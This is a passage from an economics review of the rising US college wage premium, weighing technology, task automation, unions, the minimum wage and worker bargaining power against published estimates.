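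Ohanian and colleagues then re-estimated the model on data for 1963–2019. The elasticity of substitution between unskilled labour and equipment barely moved, but the one between skilled labour and equipment rose from 0.66 to 0.76, which means they are weaker complements. The estimate rose because the model had to fit the labour share. Even so, the model's labour share ends two to four percentage points above the actual share and misses most of its fall since the early 2000s. The model fits better when they measure the labour share after subtracting depreciation, because equipment that wears out quickly now makes up more of the capital stock. On that net measure the share has no clear trend, and the model's average of 80.5 per cent is close to the observed 80.7.

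One reason they offer for the weaker complementarity is that some equipment, such as machine learning, now replaces skilled work. The formula cannot represent such a change because its elasticities are constant. Maliar, Maliar and Tsener (2020), in *Capital-Skill Complementarity and Inequality*, obtained similar elasticities from data to 2017, extended equipment and hours along straight trend lines, and forecast that the premium would keep rising until 2037, though more slowly. In the hourly data, the premium has instead fallen since 2022. Their estimates also imply equal returns on the two kinds of capital, as the investment condition requires, but Ohanian and colleagues point out that these returns average an implausible 35 to 40 per cent a year, several times any usual measure.

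A more basic challenge comes from McAdam and Willman, in *Unraveling the Skill Premium*. Krusell and colleagues had chosen to bundle equipment with skilled labour. McAdam and Willman, using US data for 1963–2008, tried the other possible bundles as well and let the productivity of each input follow its own trend. They also fitted more of the data at once: output, both wages and the cost of both kinds of capital. Three results matter here:

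- When they bundled equipment with skilled labour, they found complementarity, with elasticities of 1.82 and 0.78, close to the originals.
- When they bundled equipment with unskilled labour, the complementarity disappeared, and this version fitted better than the first.
- When they bundled the two kinds of labour together and left equipment out of the premium altogether, the fit was best of all. The elasticity between skilled and unskilled labour was 2.34, and the premium rose because skilled labour's own productivity grew faster.

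The last version is the same as the canonical model, including its unexplained trend. McAdam and Willman found that every version fitted the data very poorly if technical change raised the productivity of all inputs equally. This is evidence against the claim that equipment can explain the premium without any other bias towards skill.

| Estimate | Years | Unskilled labour and equipment | Skilled labour and equipment |
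|---|---|---|---|
| Krusell and colleagues | 1963–92 | 1.67 | 0.67 |
| Ohanian and colleagues, revised data | 1963–92 | 1.77 | 0.66 |
| Ohanian and colleagues | 1963–2019 | 1.76 | 0.76 |
| Ohanian and colleagues, net labour share | 1963–2019 | 1.73 | 0.72 |
| Maliar and colleagues | 1963–2017 | 1.71 | 0.76 |
| McAdam and Willman, equipment bundled with skilled labour | 1963–2008 | 1.82 | 0.78 |

The estimates in the table agree because they all use the same bundle. They show that the parameters are stable given the function, but they cannot show that the function is right. International evidence helps a little. *ICT Capital-Skill Complementarity and Wage Inequality* (2019) applies a similar function to 14 OECD countries and attributes much of the difference in how their premiums changed to computing and communications equipment and the number of skilled workers. But it also assumes the kind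 of function that is in dispute.

### Tasks that machines take over

In these models, equipment is a single input that suits some workers better than others. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, started instead from what computers do. Computers follow explicit rules, so they can take over tasks that people can write down as rules, which the paper calls routine. These tasks can be manual, like repetitive assembly, or mental, like bookkeeping. Computers also help people with tasks that nobody can reduce to rules, such as solving new problems, persuading and managing. As computers get cheaper, employers use them for more of the routine work, and demand for workers shifts towards the non-routine tasks that graduates more often do.

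"The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change" used the government's descriptions of occupations to measure the task content of US jobs from 1960 to 1998. Routine work declined and non-routine mental work grew fastest in the industries and occupations that took up computers most quickly. The same pattern held among workers with the same level of schooling. When converted into demand for schooling, these shifts accounted for 60 per cent of the growth in relative demand for college labour between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of this contribution came from changes within occupations that kept the same name, such as a secretary's job shifting from typing to organising.

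This is a share of the demand shift that the canonical model requires, so it depends on that model's assumptions. *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (Acemoglu and Restrepo 2022) instead estimates the effect of automation on wages directly. In its framework, production consists of many tasks, and employers assign each one to the kind of worker or machine that can do it at the lowest cost. Automation moves tasks from people to machines, which reduces the relative demand for the workers who used to do them and lowers their relative wage.

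Acemoglu and Restrepo divided the US workforce into 500 groups by sex, schooling, age, race and whether the worker was born abroad. For each group they calculated what they call task displacement. They took every industry and multiplied three numbers:

1. the share of the group's pay that it earned in that industry in 1980;
2. how concentrated the group was in routine jobs there, relative to the industry's other workers;
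3. the percentage fall in the industry's labour share that they attribute to automation.

A group's displacement is the sum of these products over all industries. Suppose a group earned 40 per cent of its pay in car making and the rest in industries that did not automate. If its members were one and a half times as likely as the average car worker to do routine jobs, and automation cut the labour share in car making by 30 per cent, the group's displacement would be 0.4 × 1.5 × 30, or 18 per cent. Managers who also earned 40 per cent of their pay in car making, but were a tenth as likely as the average car worker to do routine jobs, would have a displacement of about 1 per cent.

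Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that task displacement accounts for 50 to 70 per cent of the changes in the US wage structure between 1980 and 2016, depending on which other factors they allow for. The groups that lost the most tasks had the smallest wage gains or saw their wages fall, and much of the widening pay gap between education groups follows the same pattern. The estimate covers only changes in average pay between groups, not the growing spread of pay among people of the same sex, age and schooling.

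The third number is the weakest, because an industry's labour share can fall not only when it automates but also when firms raise their prices relative to their costs or workers lose their union. A group of workers could therefore appear to have lost tasks when it had lost bargaining power. To address this, Acemoglu and Restrepo isolated the part of each industry's fall that was associated with its use of robots, specialised software and dedicated machinery. They also added measures of rising markups and declining union membership to the wage equation, and the relation between displacement and wages did not weaken. This is strong evidence that displacement is not merely a proxy for unions or markups. It does not settle whether automation itself weakened unions, in which case the two causes would not be separate, or whether some of the lost pay was rent, meaning pay above what the workers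 could have earned elsewhere.

Estimates for particular technologies are much smaller than the 50 to 70 per cent above. Equitable Growth's *New technologies, occupational tasks, and earnings inequality in the United States* reports research attributing 17 per cent of the rise in the earnings gap between college and high-school workers from 1960 to 2000 to a range of new technologies, through their effects on the tasks within occupations. Microsoft Office was the exception, since it raised demand for non-routine work with other people and slightly narrowed the gap. The two estimates cover different years and pay gaps. The larger one is also based on the fall in each industry's labour share, which captures every kind of automation, including machines not individually identified.

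In the task framework, graduates gained because machines mostly took over other workers' tasks, so machines that do graduates' tasks should lower the premium. *Artificial intelligence and the skill premium* (2023) models robots as substitutes for low-skill workers and AI as a substitute for high-skill ones, and derives a condition under which AI lowers the premium.

The first US evidence that generative AI may be narrowing the college premium comes from Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín. According to their abstract, as quoted on Marginal Revolution, they estimate that by 2026 full exposure to generative AI was associated with 8.6 log points lower pay in an occupation, relative to no exposure. Because graduates work in more exposed occupations, this accounts for roughly 28 per cent of the premium's fall since 2022, or about 1.4 of the 5.1 log points. These figures imply that graduates' average exposure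 is about 0.17 higher than non-graduates' on a scale from zero to one. The economists call the result non-causal because other things may have slowed pay in the same white-collar occupations after 2022.

### New technologies and old ones

Both of these accounts attribute the bias to the machines themselves, whereas Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo (2026), in *The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change*, attribute it to how new the machines are. Educated workers learn new technologies faster, so a new technology at first needs many of them. As it ages, firms standardise it, write manuals and train people, until workers without degrees can use it too. The premium therefore depends on the mix of young and old technologies in use. If invention speeds up, the premium rises for as long as new technologies arrive faster than old ones become standard. When invention slows, the premium levels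 off and then falls. This can happen even if no single technology is more biased towards skill than those of a century ago.

*New Work, New Technologies, and the Skill Premium* (2026), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports on 6,259 technologies traced through the text of US patents, Wikipedia and 300 million online job advertisements. When a technology first appears, 57 per cent of the jobs connected with it require a college degree, and the share falls to 34 per cent eighty years later. Employment connected with a technology peaks about 35 years after its introduction. Inventors created 25 to 30 new technologies a year before 1970, close to 250 a year in the late 1980s and about 100 a year by the mid-2000s.

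With these facts built in, the model generates a 32 per cent increase in the college premium between 1980 and 2010, which begins to reverse in the 2010s. If the 32 per cent refers to the ratio of graduates' pay to high-school pay, it equals about 28 log points, roughly all of the observed rise. Because the model is calibrated, this result shows only that the mechanism could produce such a rise at the chosen settings. However, the model also fits differences between places, which a national trend cannot capture. New technologies reach dense cities first. The most common age of a technology is 34 years in the densest 1 per cent of cities and 48 years in the less dense half. On that basis, the model accounts for 6.2 of the 8.7 log points by which the premium rose more in cities than in rural areas between 1980 and 2005.

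The college premium rose more among young workers than among older ones, a pattern Card and Lemieux attributed to the supply of graduates. But young people also learn new technologies faster, so a wave of invention raises the premium first among them. According to NBER, this accounts for half of the extra rise among young workers. The age pattern is therefore weaker evidence for the supply explanation than it first seemed, though supply could still explain the other half.

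Autor, Chin, Salomons and Seegmiller (2026), in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, independently found a similar pattern. They defined new work as job titles that appear for the first time in the Census Bureau's list of occupations, and used the titles people wrote on their census and survey forms in 1940, 1950 and 2011–23 to identify who held those jobs. In the 2011–23 data, 18.3 per cent of workers held such jobs. People with advanced degrees were 2.9 percentage points more likely to hold one than high-school graduates in the same detailed occupation, industry and county.

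New work paid 1.8 log points more than older work done by similar people in the same kind of job and place, and this premium was about four times as large for new work linked to a technology as for other new work. The premium fades as the work gets older. Job titles introduced between 2000 and 2018 paid 4.7 log points more than older work, while those from the 1970s paid slightly less. Workers who had been in new work in 1940 also earned more in 1950, even if they had since left it, which suggests that they had acquired a lasting skill. The government's wartime factories led to new kinds of work nearby, so demand can create new work.

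These numbers support the life cycle but are a poor guide to its size. If the share of workers with a 4.7 log point pay advantage is 2.9 percentage points higher in one group than in another, the pay gap between the groups widens by about 0.1 log points. But the comparison is deliberately limited to differences within detailed occupations, industries and counties, and much of new technology's effect on pay may occur between them. Both studies also mostly compare old and new technologies, or old and new job titles, as they stood in 2011–23, rather than following each one over time. Technologies from the 1940s may need fewer graduates today because they have become standard, or because they were simpler from the start.

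### Falling pay or slower growth

Capital-skill complementarity does not predict the fall in high-school men's real earnings after 1979. In the production function of Krusell and colleagues, extra equipment raises the unskilled wage whenever m is smaller than 1 − c, and they estimate m at 0.40 and 1 − c at 0.88. On these estimates, cheaper equipment raises unskilled workers' pay by letting each of them produce more, but it raises skilled workers' pay by a larger amount. The prediction can change if the function groups equipment with unskilled labour instead, because a machine that is a close enough substitute for a worker can reduce what the worker adds to output.

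The life-cycle account, on its own, also predicts slower pay growth for workers without degrees. New technologies raise graduates' pay first and other workers' pay later, as the technologies become standard. This process does not eliminate the work that people without degrees already do.

Task displacement can lower real wages. Automation removes some of the tasks of the workers it replaces, but it also makes the whole economy more productive, which raises demand for every kind of labour. The net effect on their wages depends on how much money the machine saves. If it does for $18 what a worker did for $20, the firm gains little, the rest of the economy gains even less, and the displaced workers must compete for the tasks that remain. If it does the same work for $2, the saving is large enough to raise spending and hiring elsewhere, and the displaced workers may end up better off. Acemoglu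 and Restrepo conclude that automation since 1980 brought large changes in relative pay and only modest gains in productivity, a combination that produces real wage losses. In the canonical model, this kind of automation acts like a rise in α, the share of work activities that employers give to graduates.

Their headline figure measures the change between 1980 and 2016, so it cannot show whether employers automated these tasks in the years when high-school-educated men's wages fell most. The real minimum wage and private-sector union membership were also falling in those years.

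## The institutions account: unions and the minimum wage

Union contracts set the pay of 27 per cent of American workers in 1979 and 11.6 per cent in 2019. Economists who emphasise labour institutions see this decline, and the loss of about a third of the minimum wage's real value in the 1980s, as major reasons why workers without a degree fell so far behind graduates.

The institutions account holds that pay depends on bargaining as well as on productivity. A warehouse worker with a high-school diploma can seldom threaten to leave for a better offer, so a union contract or a legal minimum strongly affects what the job pays. A graduate usually has other offers and needs neither. When employers fight off unions and Congress leaves the minimum wage unchanged while prices rise, the warehouse worker loses out and the graduate does not, so the college premium rises even if technology has not changed.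 The Economic Policy Institute's *The enormous impact of eroded collective bargaining on wages* estimates that the decline of unions since 1979 had lowered the median worker's pay by $1.56 an hour, or 7.9 per cent, by 2017. The institute thinks only high unemployment, which it blames on the Federal Reserve and tight budgets, did more to hold down typical pay.

The account also gives a simple explanation for the fall in high-school men's real earnings, because losing a union contract lowers pay directly. That fall is hard to produce in the canonical model.

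### How unions narrow the college premium

Among men, union members used to be mostly people without degrees. Card (2001), in *The Effect of Unions on Wage Inequality in the U.S. Labor Market*, measured union density by schooling in the Current Population Survey of 1973–74 and again in 1993:

| Union density (per cent) | Men, 1973–74 | Men, 1993 | Women, 1973–74 | Women, 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
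| No high-school diploma | 35.1 | 14.3 | 17.4 | 9.8 |
| High-school diploma | 39.3 | 24.5 | 13.5 | 11.8 |
| Some college | 22.7 | 19.5 | 9.0 | 10.5 |
| College degree or more | 10.7 | 12.4 | 14.8 | 20.4 |

In the early 1970s, men with a high-school diploma were almost four times as likely as male college graduates to belong to a union, but by 1993 they were only twice as likely. Among women, college graduates were already slightly more unionised than high-school workers in 1973–74, and by 1993 they were far more so, largely because teachers had joined unions.

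Unions also raise pay more for less skilled members. Card sorted workers into ten equal groups according to the pay that their schooling, age and race would predict in a non-union job. In 1973–74 union men earned about 40 log points more than non-union men in the bottom group, but about 10 log points less in the top group. These raw gaps exaggerate how much unions favour less skilled men, because they partly reflect who gets a union job. Union employers usually have a queue of applicants, so they can turn away people with little schooling unless they have strengths that surveys don't record. Among the highly educated, a flat pay scale appeals most to people who would not earn much more elsewhere. Card therefore used earlier estimates from 1986–87, based on following the same men as they moved into and out of union jobs, which put the union pay advantage at about 30 log points in the bottom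 group and about 8 in the top.

A union contract usually sets a rate for the job, which leaves managers less room to pay two people differently for the same work. In 1973–74 the standard deviation of log pay, a measure of wage spread, was 0.35 among union men and 0.55 among non-union men. Some of that difference arises because unions organise workers who are already alike, but after controls for schooling, experience and other traits the figures are still 0.32 and 0.42. Flat pay scales mostly reduce differences between workers with the same education. They narrow the college premium only where graduates and high-school workers share an employer and a scale, or where the union restrains managers' salaries.

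Unions can also affect the pay of people who never join one. A non-union employer may raise wages to keep a union out, which economists call the threat effect. *Unions, Norms, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (Western and Rosenfeld, 2011) argues that unions had a broader influence too, because they upheld a shared sense of fair pay. It cites a 1980 survey in which large non-union companies followed union contracts closely, even in industries where nobody expected an organising drive. Unions sat on the federal pay boards of the Second World War and the Korean War, and advised on President Carter's wage guidelines in the 1970s. In 1948 General Motors and the United Auto Workers agreed on annual raises of 2 per cent plus the increase in the cost of living, and wages across manufacturing broadly followed that formula until about 1980. Many researchers date the end of these norms to 1981,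 when the Reagan administration broke an air traffic controllers' strike by hiring permanent replacements.

Unions could in principle lower non-union pay. If employers respond to union rates by hiring fewer people, the workers they don't hire must look for jobs in non-union firms, and the extra applicants push wages down there. Western and Rosenfeld report that most studies find the opposite, with higher non-union pay in heavily unionised industries and places.

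### The size of the direct effect

The direct effect of unions on the college premium works through members' own pay. To approximate its size, suppose, with invented numbers, that 35 per cent of high-school workers belong to unions and that members earn 20 log points more than similar non-members. The average high-school worker then earns 0.35 × 20, or 7 log points, above the non-union wage. If membership falls to 20 per cent, the average is 4 log points above it, so high-school pay has fallen by 3 log points. If no graduates belong to unions, the college premium rises by the same 3 log points.

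The premium actually rose by about 24 log points between 1979 and 1999, so this would account for an eighth of the rise. At the same pay advantage, union density would have to fall by 120 percentage points to account for the whole rise, which is impossible.

Card's adjusted estimates put the union pay advantage at about 20 log points in the middle of the skill range and about 10 near the top, so 20 is a reasonable figure for high-school workers and 10 for graduates. In 1973–74 the unionised share was 0.393 among high-school men and 0.107 among male graduates. Unions therefore raised average pay by 7.9 log points (0.393 × 20) for high-school men and 1.1 (0.107 × 10) for male graduates, which narrowed the men's college premium by 6.8 log points. The same calculation for 1993 gives 3.7, so the direct effect of union decline was to raise the men's premium by 3.1 log points.

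Based on Lemieux's hourly figures, the men's premium rose by about 12 log points between 1974 and 1993, so union decline would explain a quarter of the rise. The share drops below a fifth if the rise is measured from 1979, when the premium was at its lowest. By the same calculation, the direct effect of union decline would have added at most 6.8 log points to the premium even if every union had disappeared after 1974.

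For women, the same calculation gives less than one log point, assuming, as Card did, that unions raise women's pay by as much as men's. Yet the women's premium rose just as much as the men's between 1974 and 1999. The loss of women's own union membership therefore did not drive the rise in their premium, and it would be odd if the rise among men had an entirely different cause.

Card estimated how much of the rise in the variance of log pay came from unions, not their effect on the college premium. For men the variance grew from 0.258 to 0.325. A simple calculation, assuming every man is equally likely to be a union member, attributes 36 per cent of the growth to union decline. That is too high, because union men come disproportionately from the middle of the skill range and would have had similar wages anyway. When Card compared union and non-union men within each of his ten skill groups,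 the share fell to about 18 per cent, and to about 12 per cent with the adjusted pay advantages. He summarises the result as 15 to 20 per cent for men and almost nothing for women. His earlier paper *The Effect of Unions on the Distribution of Wages*, which covered men's pay from 1973 to 1987, put the share at one fifth.

Between 1973–74 and 1993, union density among men fell from 31 to 15 per cent in private firms but rose from 29 to 39 per cent in government. Much of the public-sector growth followed changes in state laws on collective bargaining, so shifting demand for skill is less likely to have caused it. Pay inequality rose in both sectors, but more slowly in government. Card calculates that the divergence in union membership could explain 50 to 80 per cent of this difference between the sectors for men and 20 to 30 per cent for women. Because computers reached government offices as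 well as private ones, comparing the sectors gives better evidence that unions restrain inequality than comparing one year with another. The evidence isn't conclusive, since governments differ from firms in other ways that affect pay, such as answering to voters.

### Rebuilding the wages of 1988

DiNardo, Fortin and Lemieux (1996), in *Labor Market Institutions and the Distribution of Wages, 1973-1992*, asked what American wages would have looked like in 1988 if institutions had stayed as they were in 1979. They wanted to see the whole distribution, because an average can hide where the change happened. Their method for unions has four steps:

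1. Take everyone in the 1988 survey, with their actual 1988 wages.
2. Estimate the probability that a person with the same schooling, experience, industry and other traits would have been a union member in 1979, and the probability in 1988.
3. Give each 1988 union member a new weight, the 1979 probability divided by the 1988 probability. Do the same for non-members with the probabilities of not belonging.
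4. Redraw the wage distribution with the new weights. Its distance from the real one is the estimated effect of union decline.

Among men with exactly 12 years of schooling and 10 to 30 years of experience, for example, 47 per cent were in unions in 1979 and 35 per cent in 1988. To restore the 1979 share, the method counts each union man in the 1988 sample as 0.47/0.35, or 1.34, men and each non-union man as 0.53/0.65, or 0.82. It leaves each person's wage unchanged. It assumes that the size of the union sector affects neither union nor non-union pay, so it leaves out the threat effect and pay norms.

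The minimum wage needed a different procedure, because it changes wages themselves. DiNardo and colleagues replaced the part of the 1988 wage distribution below the real minimum wage of 1979 with the matching part of the 1979 distribution, adjusted for changes in the mix of workers and scaled so that the total still came to 100 per cent. They assumed that the minimum wage doesn't affect anyone who earns more than it and causes no job losses. They argue that both assumptions make the estimated effect too small, because a higher minimum probably raises wages just above it, and any job losses would remove some of the lowest wages from the data. They then adjusted for other changes in the workforce, such as schooling and industry, and for supply and demand, and treated the remainder as unexplained.

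The table gives their estimates for 1979–88. The columns do not add up to 100 because they omit workforce characteristics and the unexplained part.

| Measure of inequality | Rise (log points) | Due to minimum wage (%) | Due to unions (%) | Due to supply and demand (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, standard deviation | 7.2 | 25 | 14 | 22 |
| Men, 90/50 gap | 11.9 | 0 | 34 | 27 |
| Men, 50/10 gap | 7.6 | 66 | −26 | 11 |
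| Women, standard deviation | 9.0 | 30 | 3 | 19 |
| Women, 90/50 gap | 8.5 | −3 | 17 | 56 |
| Women, 50/10 gap | 24.3 | 62 | −4 | −5 |

Union decline widened the gap between the 90th percentile and the median of men's wages and narrowed the gap between the median and the 10th percentile. Unions had raised many less skilled men into the middle of the wage distribution, and when membership fell, those men moved back down, which lowered the median.

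DiNardo and colleagues removed the causes one at a time, so the estimated effect of each depends on the order. When they reversed the order, unions explained 21 per cent of the rise in the standard deviation of men's wages instead of 14 per cent, and the minimum wage explained less. Together, the two institutions explained about 38 per cent in either order. DiNardo and colleagues concluded that institutions mattered as much as supply and demand between 1979 and 1988.

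From 1973 to 1979, the real minimum wage rose and unions grew in the public sector. Men's wage inequality fell, and the method attributes 35 per cent of the fall to the minimum wage and 26 per cent to unions. Because the estimated effects changed direction when the institutions did, they are unlikely to reflect only some peculiarity of the 1980s.

The minimum wage results depend heavily on where the cut-off is placed. The legal minimum in 1979 was $2.90, but an unusually large number of people reported earning exactly $3.00, and DiNardo and colleagues placed their cut-off there. With the cut-off at $2.90, the minimum's share of the rise in the standard deviation falls from 25 to 10 per cent for men and from 30 to 15 per cent for women. The cluster at $3.00 may be a real effect of the minimum, if employers paid slightly above it, or people may only have rounded their wages in surveys.

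Even on the larger estimates, the fall in the minimum wage explains little of the rise in the college premium. Among men with 20 to 29 years of experience, the premium rose by 14.1 log points between 1979 and 1988, and the minimum wage explains none of that. Few experienced workers with a high-school diploma earn close to the minimum, so its value hardly affects their average pay. Among men in their first ten years of work, the premium rose by 22.8 log points, and the minimum wage explains a tenth. Its decline mattered much more for the gap between young men with and without a high-school diploma, adding about 6 log points.

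### Unions and the pay of non-members

The direct effect is small partly because it excludes the effect of unions on non-union workers. Western and Rosenfeld tried to include this effect by studying full-time workers in private firms from 1973 to 2007, when the variance of men's log hourly pay rose from 0.25 to 0.35. They measured union density each year in 72 groups, one for each combination of 18 industries and four regions. In the heavily unionised groups, non-union workers earned more on average and their pay varied less.

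They then split the variance into two parts. The between-group part is the spread of average pay across groups that differ in schooling, age, race, region and unionisation, and the within-group part is the spread among people who are alike in those respects. Holding only workers' own union membership at its 1973 level removes 20 per cent of the growth in men's inequality and 2 per cent of the growth in women's. Also holding union density in each industry and region, and its link with pay, at 1973 levels raises the shares to 34 per cent for men and 20 per cent for women. By the same method, widening pay gaps between education levels explain about as much of the growth as the decline of unions does for men, and nearly twice as much for women.

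People who attribute the rise in the college premium to the decline of unions often quote the 34 per cent, but that contribution comes entirely from inequality within groups. The estimate between groups is negative, meaning that the average pay of different kinds of men would have diverged more than it did if unions had kept their 1973 strength. The gap between graduates and high-school workers is a between-group gap, so the result is evidence that unions kept the pay of workers with similar education closer together, but not that they held down the premium. However, Western and Rosenfeld's method could miss an effect on the premium. If a national norm had restrained graduates' salaries everywhere, they would count the effect of its collapse as a rising return to education.

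They also acknowledge that their comparison does not establish cause. Unions flourished in protected industries such as car making and telecommunications, where competition and new technology may have both weakened unions and widened pay gaps.

Fortin, Lemieux and Lloyd (2021), in *Labor Market Institutions and the Distribution of Wages*, use data for 1979–2017 to estimate threat effects at each point of the wage distribution. They find that including threat effects doubles the estimated contribution of union decline to the growth of men's wage inequality. The following table compares the main estimates of that contribution. The last row uses shares that the Economic Policy Institute calculated from Fortin, Lemieux and Lloyd's results.

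| Study | Years | Effects included | Share of men's rise | Share of women's rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card | 1973/74–1993 | Members only | 15–20% | almost none |
| DiNardo and colleagues | 1979–88 | Members only | 14% | 3% |
| Western and Rosenfeld | 1973–2007 | Members only | 20% | 2% |
| Western and Rosenfeld | 1973–2007 | Members and non-members | 34% | 20% |
| Fortin and colleagues | 1979–2017 | Members and non-members | 29% | 7% |

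The studies measure inequality by either the variance or the standard deviation of log pay, so the shares are only roughly comparable. The estimates for men agree well. Union decline explains a fifth or less of the rise in inequality through members' own pay, and around a third if it also lowered the pay of non-members. For women, the estimates from the two studies that include non-members differ by a factor of three.

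In Fortin and colleagues' model, the effect is larger in the upper half of the men's distribution, where union decline accounts for 37 per cent of the growth in the 90/50 gap. This gap is a closer match to the college premium than the variance is, because most people at the 90th percentile have degrees and most people at the median do not. Lemieux used the same model to estimate how union decline affected median pay, and supplied the results to the Economic Policy Institute. In 2000 the median man earned $20.95 an hour in 2020 dollars, and would have earned $22.91 if unions had kept their 1979 strength, a difference of 9 log points. If high-school men lost as much as the median man and graduates lost nothing, union decline would account for 9 of the 21 log points by which the men's premium rose between 1979 and 1999. For men and women together, the loss at the median was 6 log points, or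 about a quarter of the rise in the overall premium.

This reading is generous, because the median man is not the average high-school-educated man, and some graduates, such as teachers, belong to unions and would have gained from stronger ones. About half of the estimated effect on the 90/50 gap comes from threat effects, which nobody observes directly. Economists infer them from higher non-union pay where unions are stronger, which could have other causes.

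### The minimum wage and the lower tail

The federal minimum wage is the same in Mississippi as in Massachusetts, but it affects far more workers in Mississippi, where wages are lower. In 1999 the economist David Lee used this difference to separate the effect of the minimum from other national changes in wages. For each state and year, he calculated how far the minimum lay below the state's median wage. He found that the 50/10 gap grew most in the 1980s in low-wage states, where many people had been earning close to the minimum, which is what a falling minimum would cause. He concluded that the minimum could account for much of that decade's growth in inequality in the lower half of the distribution, especially among women.

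Lee's estimates became the best evidence for the revisionist view that much of the rise in inequality was a one-off result of policy. In 2016 Autor, Alan Manning and Christopher Smith argued that he had overstated the effect. Lee compared the 50/10 gap in each state with the minimum wage relative to the state median, so the median was part of both measures. Suppose the survey samples too many well-paid people in Ohio one year, making the measured median 3 log points too high. The 50/10 gap then looks 3 log points wider and the minimum wage looks 3 log points lower relative to the median, although neither has changed. Sampling error can therefore produce the same pattern as a real effect of the minimum wage.

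Autor and his co-authors avoided this problem by using changes in states' own minimum wage laws, which do not depend on survey errors. They also covered many more years, including the period when states began to set minimums well above the federal rate. They found that a higher minimum narrows the lower half of the distribution, but by substantially less than Lee had estimated, and that most of the widening there after 1980 had other causes. The minimum also seemed to raise some wages that were already slightly above it, but they could not rule out that this apparent spillover came from minimum-wage workers reporting slightly higher wages than they earned.

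Fortin and colleagues, by contrast, find that the falling minimum explains two thirds of the rise in inequality at the bottom of the women's wage distribution once they include spillovers. The disagreement is unresolved, and much of it depends on whether the extra pay that surveys record just above the minimum is real.

The falling minimum wage can explain a good part of what happened to the worst-paid tenth of women in the 1980s, but it matters less for the college premium. Among men, the premium kept rising for a decade after the gap between median and 10th-percentile wages had stopped growing. The falling minimum also cannot explain why experienced men with a high-school diploma fell so far behind graduates.

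### Testing whether unions raise pay

All the union estimates so far start by comparing members with non-members. Card improved on this by following men who changed jobs, but people who move into a union job usually change employer as well. If unions tend to organise firms that already paid well, some of the union pay advantage comes from the firm, and losing the union would reduce workers' pay by less than the estimates imply.

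Union elections allow a cleaner test. When enough employees ask for a union, the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that oversees private-sector organising, holds a vote, and a majority obliges the employer to bargain. Workplaces where the union won by one vote should otherwise be much like those where it lost by one vote. In a 2004 paper, John DiNardo and David Lee compared such workplaces using elections held between 1984 and 1999. Union victories had close to no effect on wages and only small effects on employment and business survival. If new unions do not raise pay, it is harder to believe that the loss of unions lowered it by 20 log points a member.

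Defenders of the institutions account reply that close elections are not typical. A union backed by barely half the workforce cannot credibly threaten a strike, and the employer has a strong incentive to drag out talks on a first contract. In 2012 David Lee and Alexandre Mas found support for this in share prices and union elections from 1961 to 1999. On average, a union victory cost shareholders at least $40,500 per newly unionised worker, which suggests that investors expected higher pay or lower profits. The cost was near zero in close elections and grew as the union's share of the vote rose.

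The close-election result may not hold for the whole decline of unions, for two further reasons. An employer who has just won by a single vote may raise wages to prevent a second attempt. Pay would then rise whether the union won or lost, and the comparison would miss the threat effect. More important, most workers who lost union jobs after 1979 did not lose them in elections. Western and Rosenfeld attribute the largest part of the fall in density to employment growth outside the old strongholds of manufacturing, construction, transport and communications. Unions in those industries had bargained for decades and were much stronger than a new union that had won by one vote. So the election studies are good evidence that new unions achieved little after 1984, but weaker evidence about what the older ones had achieved.

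Recent research on Canadian universities supports both halves of that reading. The American Economic Association's *Unionization and wage inequality* (2026) describes a study by Michael Baker and four co-authors, who used salary records for full-time faculty from 1970 to 2022. Universities unionised in different years, so the researchers could compare salaries before and after each union's certification with those at universities that had not yet unionised. Before certification, salaries at unionising universities had grown no faster than elsewhere. Afterwards they rose by 2.4 per cent in the first year and 6.1 per cent by the sixth. The gain was 12.4 per cent at the 10th percentile of salaries, and there was no detectable gain at the 90th. The cause was the salary floors that unions negotiated in nearly all the first contracts the researchers examined.

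This is unusually good evidence that unions make pay more equal, because the same institutions are observed before and after unionisation. However, it covers a single, highly educated profession, so although it shows that union pay floors compress professors' salaries, it cannot show how unions affect the gap between professors and cleaners. The gains came almost entirely at universities that unionised before 1996. The effect was close to zero at those that unionised later, much as it was in the American close elections.

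An average pay advantage can therefore be a poor guide to what workers lost when particular unions shrank. *What Do (Thousands of) Unions Do?* (Derenoncourt, Gerard and colleagues, 2025) treats the pay advantage as specific to each union, whereas the direct-effect calculation for high-school men used 20 log points for every union. The fall of 15 percentage points in density would have lowered average high-school pay by 4.5 log points if it had come from strong unions with an advantage of 30 log points, but by less than one if it had come from weak unions with an advantage of 5.

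## The worker-power account: weaker bargaining, higher profits and a higher premium

When a union wins higher pay without higher output, the money often comes out of profits. Likewise, when workers lose bargaining strength, others should gain what they lose. On this reasoning, the worker-power account holds that since about 1980 workers without degrees have lost much of their share of firms' rents, meaning earnings above what it takes to keep workers and investment in place. In this account, owners received most of the money as profit, and managers received some of it as salary. Weaker bargaining would then have raised both profits and the college premium.

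A hypothetical firm has 100 to divide after paying for materials and replacing worn-out equipment. Workers without degrees receive 50, graduates 30 and owners 20. The workers without degrees then lose bargaining power, and their pay falls to 45. If owners keep 4 of the 5 and pay 1 to graduate managers, profit rises to 24 and graduates' pay to 31. With no change in technology, productivity or the number of people in each group, graduates' relative pay rises by 13.8 log points, of which 10.5 come from the other workers' loss and 3.3 from the managers' gain.

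### What workers lost

In *The Declining Worker Power Hypothesis* (Brookings, 2020), the economists Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers argue that declining worker power raised profits. They define worker power as workers' ability to raise their pay above what they would otherwise get. It can come from a union, the threat of one, or managers who run a firm partly in the workers' interest. They attribute its decline mainly to weaker unions, a lower real minimum wage, shareholder pressure on managers to cut labour costs, and the outsourcing of jobs such as cleaning and security. They attribute less of it to foreign competition and new technology.

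No survey records rents, so Stansbury and Summers inferred them from pay gaps between workers who look alike in the Current Population Survey. They used the gap between union and non-union workers, the gap between each industry and retail trade, and the gap between larger firms and those with fewer than 100 employees. For unions the calculation is

union rents as a share of all pay = 1 − 1/[1 + c × (e^u − 1)]

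where c is the share of workers under union contracts and u is the union pay advantage in natural logs. They estimate that u fell from 0.21 in 1982 to 0.15 in 2019. If contracts cover 20 per cent of workers at the 1982 advantage, union rents are 4.5 per cent of all pay. If they cover 7 per cent at the 2019 advantage, the figure is 1.1 per cent.

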